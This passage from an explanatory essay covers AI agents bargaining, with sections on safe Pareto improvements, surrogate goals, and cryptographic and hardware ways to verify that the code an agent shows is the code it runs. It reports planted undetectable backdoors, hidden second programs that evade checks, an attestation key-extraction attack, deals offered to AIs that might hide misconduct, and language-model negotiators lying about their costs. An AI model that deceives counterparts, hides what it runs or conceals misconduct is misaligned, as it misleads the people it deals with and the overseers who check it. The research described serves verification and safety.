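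The protocol still rewards speed, because the first agent to publish usually wins. That agent would prefer a commitment that binds at once, so the delay helps only if agents cannot easily commit themselves by other means. B might also keep its demand despite publishing second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness.

### Two ideas of a fair division

Even agents that want only a fair share can make demands that add up to more than the prize. Suppose a fight would cost A 0.05 and B 0.15 of the prize, instead of 0.1 each. A strong B would then expect 0.55 from fighting, and A would expect 0.25. If they equally divided the 0.2 saved by not fighting, A would get 0.35 and B 0.65. If they divided the prize according to their chances of winning, A would get 0.3 and B 0.7. An A bound to the first rule and a B bound to the second would together demand 1.05, so they would fight and lose 0.2 because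 their demands exceeded the prize by 0.05.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Julian Stastny and colleagues argued that methods for training cooperative agents can fail when there are several reasonable ways to cooperate and each agent prefers a different one. In their experiments, agents that could follow more than one standard of fairness cooperated much more often. But an agent that accepts its rival's standard too readily is easy to exploit, and one that resists exploitation will sometimes fail to agree with an honest rival.

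The Effective Altruism Foundation suggests that an agent could bind itself to carry out a threat only if its rival rejects a particular fair split. Two agents that calculate this split the same way would avoid a fight, but only if their estimates of each other's payoffs also matched. They might do better to bind themselves to a procedure, such as alternating offers, than to a single split.

### Improving every outcome

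Agents that can't agree on a division may still agree to make a collision less destructive. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider owners who let representatives play a game for them. Before the game, the owners can jointly tell their representatives to use only some of the available strategies and to value the outcomes differently. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves no owner worse off, and some better off, however the representatives would have played the original game. The owners therefore don't need to predict or agree on how the original game would have turned out.

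Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe a version in which the players need no representatives. In a variant of Chicken, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never do this, because swerving is always better. But the players can agree in advance to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, then act according to what they wrote and make payments to each other.

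| What the players write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only one player writes "dare", or neither does, the second player concedes and the two share the resulting 8. If both write "dare", they draw lots and collide 5 times in 12; otherwise, both swerve.

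Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling does not change which risks a player is willing to take, so both players should write down whatever they would have done in the original game. Every outcome is then at least as good for both. The reasoning assumes that players ignore any option that is always worse than another, and that they play games with the same structure the same way.

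A and B cannot improve their own game in this way. They already share the whole saving in every outcome except a collision, so neither can gain unless the other loses. Any rescaling they agreed to would have to leave the payoffs of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 unchanged, and would then also leave the collision payoff of 0 unchanged.

The agents can still gain with the help of an outsider. Suppose they sell a contract that pays its holder 1 if their demands collide. They agree that in that case they will make peace, hand the whole saving to the holder and keep 0 each, which is what a fight would have given them. If each binds itself half the time, the contract is worth 0.25. Each agent then receives 0.125 in advance and expects 0.5 in total instead of 0.375, and they never fight. For this to work, the agents must not bind themselves before the sale, the buyer must not influence how they play, and the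 agents must not learn the price until afterwards, since it could reveal what the buyer expects them to do.

These agreements need less transparency than the original scheme. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) point out in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that it is hard to prove a representative follows altered values without showing how it makes decisions. But anyone who watches the game can check whether the players kept to what they wrote, so a court could enforce the agreement.

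### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement designed for threats. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a company unless the company leaves a market. The company can instruct its AI agent to care as much about stopping the rival from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent would refuse three times in ten and the advertisements would cost the company $1,000, the switch saves the company $300 on average and leaves the rival no worse off.

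The rival must believe that the agent will treat a threat to burn money like the original threat. If the two are equally effective and equally easy to make, the rival has no reason to switch, so the Effective Altruism Foundation proposes a surrogate goal that is slightly easier to threaten. It warns that the agent might then adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, then a third to protect the second, and so on. Each step would make threats easier, and the agent might give up more than it would have with one surrogate.

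In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and compared how often a model gave in to each. Simply instructing the model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Training it to respond to both threats alike worked much better, as did using three separate prompts to have it detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version without seeing the original.

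The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and others of that generation, and they could only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues note that an equivalent response is harder to define when an agent has more options, such as running its own advertisements to counter an attack. The experiment did not test whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal and redirect its threats.

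### Programs that renegotiate

Players may disagree about which safe improvement to adopt, as they did about the original deal. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, offer a partial solution for players who submit programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default way of playing. If the defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome, the programs switch to an alternative that both accept, or keep their defaults if there is none.

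Their example is a meeting that two people want to schedule through AI assistants. Each gets nothing if the assistants choose different times.

| Time both assistants choose | First person's payoff | Second person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

Each person expects the other's program to yield, so each submits a program that insists on its owner's favourite slot. Neither acts irrationally given what they expect, but they don't meet and both get 0.

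Now suppose each program also lists the alternatives it would accept after such a clash. The first person's program accepts slot 1 and anything else that gives the second person at most 1. The second person's program accepts slot 2 and anything else that gives the first person at most 1. Slot 3 is on both lists, so the two people meet then and each gets 1. The first person risks nothing by accepting slot 3, because if the second person's program had also accepted slot 1, the programs would have chosen slot 1, which is better for the first person and no worse for the second.

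A payoff of 1 is the least either person gets in any efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair of minimum payoffs the Pareto meet minimum, and they prove that under certain beliefs players can secure it without first agreeing on a particular compromise. Each player must be certain of two things:

- If the other program does not itself renegotiate, it will treat a program that is willing to renegotiate exactly as it would treat that program's default.
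- If a player adds alternatives that raise the other side's payoff no higher than its minimum, or than what it would have got anyway, the other program will not withdraw any alternative it would otherwise have accepted. It may only add alternatives of the same kind.

With these beliefs, no player expects to lose by adding such alternatives, whatever program it was going to submit. If both add them, each gets at least its minimum. The theorem does not show that players expect to gain by adding them, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an indifferent player does so. The players must know each other's payoffs, and their programs must use the same rule for choosing among alternatives that both accept. The players have no reason to argue over that rule, because either could get the same results under another rule by changing its list.

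DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that rational players may get no more than this minimum, which is sometimes worth very little. A and B can divide their prize in any way, and even a division that gives B nothing is efficient. Their minimums are therefore below what they would get by fighting, so the theorem guarantees them nothing useful. If they could choose only divisions that gave each at least a quarter of the saving, the minimum would be 0.25 each.

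Even then, renegotiation could leave the agents worse off if it changed their demands. Without it, each agent binds itself half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.375. If renegotiation raised each agent's payoff from a collision from 0 to 0.25, an agent would never do worse by binding itself than by staying flexible. If both therefore always bound themselves, each would get only 0.25. The theorem does not rule this out, because it holds each agent's expectations of the other fixed when comparing programs with and without renegotiation.

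## Proving that the code shown is the code that runs

Programs that read each other can keep the peace only if each reads the program that the other will actually run. The models above take this for granted, but A could show B a peaceful program and run a different one. Suppose A shows B a program that gives B a share equal to its chance of winning and never strikes. Before opening its files, B needs good reason to believe four claims:

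- The file exists, and A cannot later pass off a different file as the original.
- The file produced this output, such as the offer that B has just received.
- Nothing else is running, such as a second program that could strike.
- The file will still govern A's behaviour tomorrow.

If B is 90 per cent sure of each claim and the claims are independent, all four are true with probability 0.66. That is just below the 2/3 at which disclosure becomes worthwhile, so B does slightly better by not disclosing its files.

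### Why weights do not reveal behaviour

B may learn little even from a genuine file. B could work out what a short program would do by reading it line by line, but a neural network's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "do not strike". B can test the network on some prompts, but not on every possible one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

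A could also hide a trigger on purpose. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that lets a secret change to the input switch the output, and that no feasible amount of testing will find it. For some simple kinds of network, even someone with all the weights and training data cannot detect the backdoor.

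The same weights also behave differently with different instructions, memories and tools. A could make B's task easier by putting a short, readable program between its network and the outside world to block any strike, whatever the network outputs. B would then have to understand the program rather than A's network, but would also need to know that A can act only through that program.

### Fixing a file without showing it

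A cryptographic commitment fixes the contents of a file before anyone else sees them. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, compare it to a sealed envelope. The sender first sends a string, and the receiver cannot feasibly work out the contents from it. Cryptographers call this property hiding. The sender later opens the envelope by sending a key. No key can open it to different contents, and this property is called binding.

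A simple way to commit is to publish a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from the file. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint. Before hashing the file, the sender should add a long random string to it. Otherwise, a rival who knew the secret was a whole-number price below 1,000 could compute all 1,000 fingerprints and look for a match.

Committing to an ordinary file takes a fraction of a second and requires no trusted third party. But the commitment is evidence only that the file exists, because A could commit to a peaceful program and never run it. A might also refuse to open the envelope. In Halpern and colleagues' example game, a player who destroys the envelope loses, and a bargain needs a similar rule.

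### Proving one property of a hidden rule

An agent may want to prove something about a file and keep the rest secret. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) shows how a seller can commit to a pricing rule, prove that it has certain properties, and apply it without ever publishing it. A seller might want this because a buyer who knows the rule could work out the seller's costs from the price. Goethe once told his lawyer a secret minimum price, but the lawyer leaked it to the publisher, who could then bid exactly that amount.

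A zero-knowledge proof can replace the lawyer. It convinces the receiver that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a seller's secret price is 5, which is 101 in binary, and everyone knows that the price is a whole number from 0 to 7. The seller commits to each binary digit separately, using two public numbers, g and h. For each digit, it chooses a secret exponent and publishes h raised to that exponent if the digit is 1, or g raised to that exponent if the digit is 0. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime.

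With g = 2, h = 3 and the prime 23, the seller might publish 12, 13 and 9, the remainders of 3⁴, 2⁷ and 3². The buyer cannot tell which digits are 1, because each remainder could come from a power of either base. With such small numbers, the seller could find the exponent for the other base and later claim either digit. Real systems use primes with hundreds of digits, for which nobody knows a feasible way to find that exponent on an ordinary computer.

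The buyer then reports what the item is worth to it. If it reports 5 or more, the seller reveals the exponents and sells at 5. If it reports 2, the seller must prove that the price is at least 3 without revealing what it is. A three-digit binary number is at least 3 exactly when its first or second digit is 1 and its first or third digit is 1. The seller therefore proves that it knows the exponent in base h of either 12 or 13, and the exponent in base h of either 12 or 9.

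To prove that it knows the exponent of 12, which is 4, the seller could proceed as follows:

1. It chooses another secret number, 7, and sends 3⁷, which leaves 2.
2. The buyer replies with a random number, 3.
3. The seller computes 7 + 3 × 4 = 19. Powers of 3 repeat after every 11 steps here, so it subtracts 11 and sends 8.
4. The buyer checks that 3⁸ equals 2 × 12³. Both leave 6.

The secret number 7 disguises the exponent, so the buyer does not learn the exponent. A seller who did not know the exponent could prepare for only one possible reply, and with large numbers it would almost never guess the right one. To prove that it knows at least one of two exponents, the seller runs two such proofs together, and the numbers used in step 2 must add up to the buyer's random number. The seller can choose one of these numbers in advance and fake that proof, but the buyer's number then determines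 the other, so the seller must know the exponent for the other proof. The buyer cannot tell which proof is fake.

The same method can show that a hidden rule is incentive compatible. Canetti and colleagues describe a seller with two secret prices. If half the buyer's reported value is at least the first price, the buyer gets a half chance of the item. If it is also at least the second price, the buyer gets the item for certain and pays the sum of the two prices. If the prices were 4 and 2, a buyer with a value of 7 would get nothing by telling the truth, but could get the item for 6 by claiming a value of 8. A buyer can never gain by lying if the first price is no higher than the second, so the seller proves only that the prices are in this order.

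Canetti and colleagues prove that a seller can hide any mechanism this way, however complicated, while still proving whichever properties it wants to reveal. The parties have to trust their own software and the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard. A large quantum computer would undermine that assumption for the examples above. The computations in these examples are small enough to run on a smartwatch. The proof exposes a seller that departs from its rule but does not stop the seller from doing so. Somebody must therefore still be able to punish a breach.

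B could prove its strength in a similar way. Suppose an auditor signs a report that gives B's chance of winning and the location of its weak point. B can prove that the signed report puts its chance at 0.7 without revealing the location. B then no longer needs A to promise not to strike, only to share the gain. But A has to trust the auditor, because the proof cannot show that the report is accurate.

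### Proving what a model computed

Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover a neural network's calculations. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights and attaches a proof to each reply. The proof system turns the calculation into a huge set of equations between whole numbers. The checker tests random combinations of these equations, and even one false equation would almost certainly make the test fail.

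Neural networks normally use rounded decimals, and their results can change with the hardware or the order of additions. Proving that a particular model ran therefore requires a version of it that uses only whole numbers, and this version differs slightly from the original. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the whole-number version of a model with 32 billion parameters has the same most likely next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time.

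The following measurements come from different hardware, so they show only the rough scale of the costs.

| System | Model | Proving speed | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 tokens a second | 18.78 MB | 17 seconds |

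The zkLLM measurements are from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). FlashProve is a prototype that the AI company Anthropic built with outside researchers. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof takes about 72 times as much processor time as ordinary use of the same model, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 14.3 hours for an earlier system, VerInf, to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, which is small compared with what is at stake in most bargains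 worth verifying.

FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but it handles at most 1,024 tokens and does not check replies that involve random choices. Solberg notes that a reply that has been cut short still passes as complete. Sable covers the whole reply, including random choices and where it stops, for up to 16,384 tokens. But its proofs leak information, and after about 20,000 of them an observer could recover secret weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Users also have to trust the checking software. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's design correct in Lean, but does not promise that the code people run matches the design exactly.

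*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a spot check that takes much less computation. The prover commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, then reveals only the values and weights along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.4 milliseconds. However, the proof exposes some of the weights, and checking one path can miss a change elsewhere in the network.

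Other proofs concern where a model came from. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to training. Committing to the weights takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. Proving the parts of the calculation that the method covers takes 16 to 131 seconds for models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Such a proof could reassure B that A trained its model as agreed, but B would still need to predict what that training produced.

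All these proofs concern a particular calculation. A could attach a valid proof to a peaceful reply and then strike with another program.

### Hardware that vouches for its software

Attestation is a signed statement by trusted hardware about which software it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip. When A's program loads, the chip computes the program's fingerprint. B sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number and the fingerprint together. B checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the file B has read. The random number prevents A from reusing an old statement. The chip also encrypts the program's memory so the machine's owner cannot easily read or alter it.

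Attestation takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. Marcin Chrapek and colleagues found in 2025 that running language models in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 processor reduced their output by 4 to 8 per cent. But B has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of a machine that A holds. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They used it to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD chips, and anyone with such a key can forge attestations.

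An attestation also covers only the machine that signed it, and only at the moment of signing. A can make the assurance last longer by storing something valuable in the chip, such as the key to an escrow account, which the chip releases only to a program with the agreed fingerprint. If A replaces the program, A loses access to the money.

### Computing a result together

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their private data without showing the data to each other. Suppose three firms with costs of 5, 8 and 4 want to know the total. Each splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and gives one to each of the others. Each firm then adds up the parts it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 17, but no firm has learned another's cost. More complex versions can compare numbers or run a neural network.

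A and B could use this method to learn whether B's files show that it is strong, without A seeing the files. The stronger versions prevent a participant from departing from the agreed calculation, but not from entering false data. A buyer and a seller could run any pricing mechanism this way without a mediator, but each would still have the same reasons to misstate its value. Secrecy also depends on the participants not pooling their parts. In the example above, two firms that pooled theirs could work out the third firm's cost.

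*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports that the method adds significant overhead, much of it from communication between the parties. In 2023, Ye Dong and colleagues took about five minutes to generate one token from a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Technique | The file exists | It produced this output | Nothing else is running | It will govern tomorrow | What B must trust |
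|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Yes | No | No | No | Cryptographic assumptions |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, with a commitment | Yes | No | No | The same, and the checking software |
| Attestation | Yes | Yes | Only on that machine | Only if a change of program forfeits something | The manufacturer and the machine's physical security |
| Multi-party computation | No | Yes, from whatever data the parties enter | No | No | That participants do not pool their parts |

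### The warhead test

Nuclear inspectors face a physical version of this problem. They want to confirm that an object marked for dismantling is a real warhead, but its design is secret. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed that inspectors compare the object with a template, a warhead they already accept as genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile.

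A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and detectors behind it count how many arrive at each point. The raw counts would form a picture of the warhead, so the host secretly preloads each detector with the count needed to reach a fixed total. If the host expects 300 neutrons at one point and the total is 1,000, it preloads that detector with 700. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, so the inspectors see only a uniform result with random scatter.

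The host might try to hide a fake by loading the detectors to suit it. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the template and which on the object. If the host has loaded one set to suit the fake, the inspectors will put that set behind the template half the time and see an uneven result. After five rounds with fresh detectors, the host would have about a 3 per cent chance of escaping detection.

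Glaser and colleagues tested the idea in computer simulations. In 2016, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues built a working version and used it to compare arrangements of metal cubes. Its detectors contain no electronics in which either side could hide something. In 2018, Jayson Vavrek and colleagues demonstrated another method, also on stand-ins for warheads, that can also detect when one isotope has been substituted for another. Both methods depend on a genuine template, and neither can rule out that the host has other warheads hidden elsewhere.

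### Fake copies and hidden computation

If agents send copies to inspect each other, as Clifton and colleagues suggest, a sealed box can keep secrets from leaking, but it cannot show that the agents sent the right copies. B could submit a copy edited to look strong, or A could submit a peaceful copy while running an aggressive one elsewhere. A could even keep an inactive copy that is set to start on a certain date. B would learn more by inspecting the machine A is negotiating through, but without attestation A controls what that machine reports.

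Another proposal is for A and B to build a successor together and give it control of the prize. Both can watch its construction on neutral ground, so neither has to inspect a machine that the other controls. Countries and companies do something similar when they set up a joint organisation with its own staff and rules. However, A and B must first agree on what the successor should want, which is the bargain they were trying to settle. Each must also be sure that the other has handed over its resources and is not secretly building a rival, because the successor can enforce a division of what it holds but cannot prevent attacks with resources the builders kept.

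A less ambitious method is an auditable log, in which A records every step of its computation and B can rerun any entries to check whether the agreed code gives the recorded results. If A falsified 1 per cent of the entries, B would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one by checking 300 at random. But a second program that A ran in secret would not appear in the log.

To rule out a second program, B would have to know how much computing power A has. Suppose A's machines can do 100 units of work a second and the agreed program needs 60. B could require A to use the other 40 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. If A secretly knew a method that solved them 25 per cent faster, it would need only 32 units, leaving 8 for a second program. A might also own machines that B doesn't know about. Even an honest A would give up 40 per cent of its capacity, which it might need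 to defend itself, so it is unlikely to accept this for long.

Making hidden programs harmless may be easier than proving that there are none. If a strike requires a password that only an attested program holds, no other program can carry it out. This protects B only against attacks that depend on the password.

### Proof of restraint in pricing

*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) examines what verification can do in ordinary trade. Suppose the owners of a selling agent and a buying agent both want the buyer to keep 20 per cent of an item's value. If the selling agent estimates the value at $110 and the buying agent estimates it at $100, the seller asks for $88 and the buyer will pay at most $80. They do not trade, although both follow the same rule honestly.

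Proof that the seller followed its rule would not help, because the agents disagree about the item's value. Evidence about what the seller knows might help if it raised the buyer's estimate to $110. If the buyer instead suspects that the seller is charging more than its rule allows, an attestation that the agreed code produced the price would resolve the suspicion, but evidence about the item's value would not.

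A claim that a price is fair by an agreed standard may depend on evidence of what the owner authorised, which data the agent used and whether the agreed code ran. Xie multiplies the coverage of these three kinds of evidence, so if each covers 90 per cent of what it should, together they cover 73 per cent. Even complete coverage would not establish the item's true value or whether 20 per cent is a fair share. The proof of restraint applies only to the rule and inputs the parties specified.

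Within those limits, verification can make both sides more flexible. In Xie's numerical example, without attestation, the seller lets its agent charge some buyers a higher price, and the buyer insists on keeping at least 25 per cent of the estimated value. With attestation, the seller binds its agent to the lower price and the buyer asks for only 5 per cent. The seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10, before the cost of attestation. This result depends on the assumption that restraint earns the seller five times as much future goodwill when the seller can prove that restraint.

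Sellers may still provide too little proof, because part of the benefit goes to buyers, who no longer need to run their own checks. They may also provide too much of the kind of evidence that only persuades buyers to pay more.

### When only one side can inspect the other

An AI system that bargains with its developer cannot demand the same evidence that the developer can. The developer can read the system's weights, test copies of it in invented situations and choose most of what it learns about the world, while the system cannot inspect the developer at all.

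This matters because some researchers want to offer deals to AI systems whose goals may conflict with their developers'. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes proposals to give such a system money or computing time if it works in good faith or reveals its own misconduct. The system would have reason to doubt the offer, since developers often deceive models in tests. Confessing could also lead the developer to modify it or take it out of use, much as disclosure would expose B to a strike.

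Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tried a small version of this with the model Claude 3 Opus. They let it object to tasks and, in some cases, offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It accepted the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and they paid the money. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objections to Fish. The experiment does not show what such a system would accept as payment or whether the model believed the offer.

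Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) sets out rules a developer could adopt to make its offers believable. The developer would reserve a pair of markers for statements it guarantees to be honest, and train its models to recognise the markers. It would filter them out of what users type, log every time they are used, and have a compliance officer report on their use each quarter. Employees could expose violations without retaliation.

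The guarantee has two exceptions. Training text from the internet may contain the markers around false statements, and a developer may test some models on misuse of the markers if it has trained those models not to rely on them. Without the markers, developers could still deceive models in experiments, but they would not make false offers of cooperation to a model unaware of the policy, except in some security tests. The developer would also keep the weights of deployed models so that it could later compensate them for harm they suffered by helping it, though the draft states this as an intention, not a firm commitment.

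The filter has to be very reliable. Suppose a model gains 1 by accepting a genuine offer and loses 4 by accepting a fake one, so it should accept only if the offer is at least 80 per cent likely to be genuine. Suppose also that there are 99 fake offers for every genuine one, and that every genuine offer carries the markers. If only 1 fake in 1,000 carries them, a marked offer is genuine with probability 0.91, and the model should accept it. If 1 fake in 100 does, the probability falls to about 0.50, and the model should refuse.

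The markers are cheap talk, because a dishonest developer can type them as easily as an honest one. They are credible only if a developer would lose something by misusing them. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, which could let courts enforce a developer's promises. Forethought relies more on a public record of the policy and its use, which models would encounter in their training data. A developer could fabricate that record, but Forethought thinks advanced models could plausibly tell real discussions from invented ones.

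## How language-model agents behave when they bargain

Language models already bargain on people's behalf. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 about seventy Anthropic employees told Claude models what they wanted to buy and sell, and let the models negotiate. The models closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. An agent like this has information the other side wants, such as the most its owner would pay. In most experiments on such agents, they can only make claims about this information, and nothing stops them from lying.

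### Talk about prices

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five language models haggle over household goods such as rice and tinned tuna, with each model playing both buyer and seller. The buyer's highest acceptable price was always above the seller's lowest. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a price and a message at the same time. They traded at the midpoint of the two prices once the buyer's was at least as high as the seller's, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-price procedure. In some conditions both agents knew both limits, in others only one did, and in others each knew only its own limit and the range of the other's. Each model bargained 80 times under each of the four conditions.

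In the experiment, the agent that knew only its own limit got more of the gain from trade than the rival that knew both limits. Standard theory predicts that the better-informed agent will capture most of the gain.

| Model | Buyer's share when only the seller knew both limits | Seller's share when only the buyer knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
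| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

When both agents knew each other's limits, they split the gain almost equally. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that uninformed agents opened with extreme prices and informed agents moved towards those prices. If so, ignorance had the same effect as the broken radio in the story about Schelling, because the side that knew more did the adjusting. But the theory they cite covers bargains in which one side can make a final offer or gain by delaying. Their agents made simultaneous offers, so some of the difference between the agents' behaviour and the theory may come from the rules rather than from mistakes.

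The informed agents were rarely candid. In one bargain between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a seller whose limit was $1.29 offered to sell for $1.95, 51 per cent more, and called this a fair price. GPT-5.2 scored every conversation for honesty from 0, an outright lie, to 4, full openness. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the level for misleading but technically true statements. Uninformed agents scored between 2.3 and 2.7 on a similar scale of credulity, where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them.

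The more trusting side got more of the gain, so credulity can't explain how the agents divided it. Each model bargained against a copy of itself, so any extra share one copy got by lying came from the other, and every model averaged about half the gain. Comparing the models therefore doesn't show whether lying gets an agent a larger share.

A false claim may also prevent a deal. In a bargain described by Erdogan and colleagues, a seller run by Claude Sonnet 5 had a cost of 22.4, and a buyer run by GPT-5.1 valued the item at 26.6. When the buyer offered 25, the seller replied that this was below its cost, although it had noted a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning. The buyer then privately estimated the seller's cost at somewhat above 25 and raised its offer to 26. The seller said that this was below its cost too, and they failed to agree, losing a joint gain of 4.2. This is a single conversation,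 and Erdogan and colleagues do not claim that it shows deceptive intent or that the lie caused the outcome.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment tests cheap talk, since no agent could prove its limit, but not Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because the two sides' ranges never overlapped. For example, the seller's limit for a kilogram of rice was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a fixed price of $2.10 would have suited every pair. The agents closed at least 97.5 per cent of deals under every condition, but this is therefore little evidence of how they would do in harder cases, where a trade might not be worthwhile.

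Miceli-Barone and colleagues made a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, a tougher bargainer by training it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only its own share of the gain. Training an informed buyer moved the average price in the buyer's favour by about 45 per cent of the gain. Training an informed seller moved it in the seller's favour by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the method, and with the larger shift the average price was above the untrained buyer's limit. Honesty scores fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers.

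When one model learned both roles by bargaining with itself, it closed fewer deals and lost up to 14 per cent of the possible gain in the conditions where one side was uninformed. In the example Miceli-Barone and colleagues give, this model's messages were the same bland pleasantries as before training, but its offers went beyond the other side's limit. Most of the change may therefore come from harder demands rather than more persuasive lies.

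### An order that reveals demand

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Liang and Xu let agents signal through the contract. A seller makes goods for $30 each and a buyer resells them for $60. Average demand is equally likely to be 80 or 40 units, and only the buyer knows which. The two take turns proposing an order quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Each refusal reduces the value of a later deal, and both sides know by how much.

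The most profitable order is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. A low-demand buyer therefore loses nothing by ordering 40, but a high-demand buyer that orders 40 to make its demand look low cuts the total gain from about $2,160 to $1,200.

This deters the high-demand buyer only if its share of the gain is large enough. Suppose the seller believes what the order implies and always gives the buyer the same share of the gain the seller expects. If that share is half, a high-demand buyer gets about $1,080 by ordering 80 and $720 by ordering 40. If it is 13 per cent, the buyer gets about $280 by ordering 80 and $360 by ordering 40. The buyer gains by posing as a low-demand buyer only if its share is below about 20 per cent. Impatient buyers should be the most tempted to do this, because they get the smallest shares.

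Liang and Xu compared the behaviour of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each side's plan is optimal at every stage given its beliefs, and those beliefs are consistent with the other side's plan. The main comparison covers 2,160 negotiations in which a model bargained with a copy of itself.

| | Equilibrium | Language models |
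|---|---|---|
| Rounds to agreement | 1.25 | 2.98 |
| Share of the possible gain, ignoring delay | 100% | 95% |
| Share of the possible gain, after the cost of delay | 96% | 66% |
| Buyer's share when the buyer is much less patient | 13% | 40% |
| Buyer's share when the seller is much less patient | 91% | 71% |

The models reached a deal in 98.9 per cent of negotiations, but they took too long and divided the gain too evenly. The loss from delay depends on the prompts, which told agents that each extra round would reduce their payoff by 10 to 60 per cent. A real exchange of messages takes seconds, so Liang and Xu treat this loss as a stress test rather than an estimate of what slow bargaining costs firms.

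Buyers that moved first mostly revealed their type, with opening orders that averaged 78 units under high demand and 42 under low demand. Sellers that moved first proposed about 60 units, the average of the two, which suits neither type of buyer. In equilibrium, a seller opens with an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer counters.

Another language model classified the buyers' messages and private reasoning. On average, low-demand buyers tried to reveal their type in 65 per cent of their turns, compared with 22 per cent for high-demand buyers. High-demand buyers posed as the other type in 14 per cent of turns, compared with 1 per cent for low-demand buyers. Both differences fit the theory, but high-demand buyers posed least often when they were least patient, which is when the theory predicts the most posing.

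Liang and Xu conclude that the models did not adjust their behaviour to this incentive. But even the least patient buyers got 40 per cent of the gain on average, about twice the share below which posing would be worthwhile in the calculation above. With sellers this generous, most high-demand buyers had little reason to pose.

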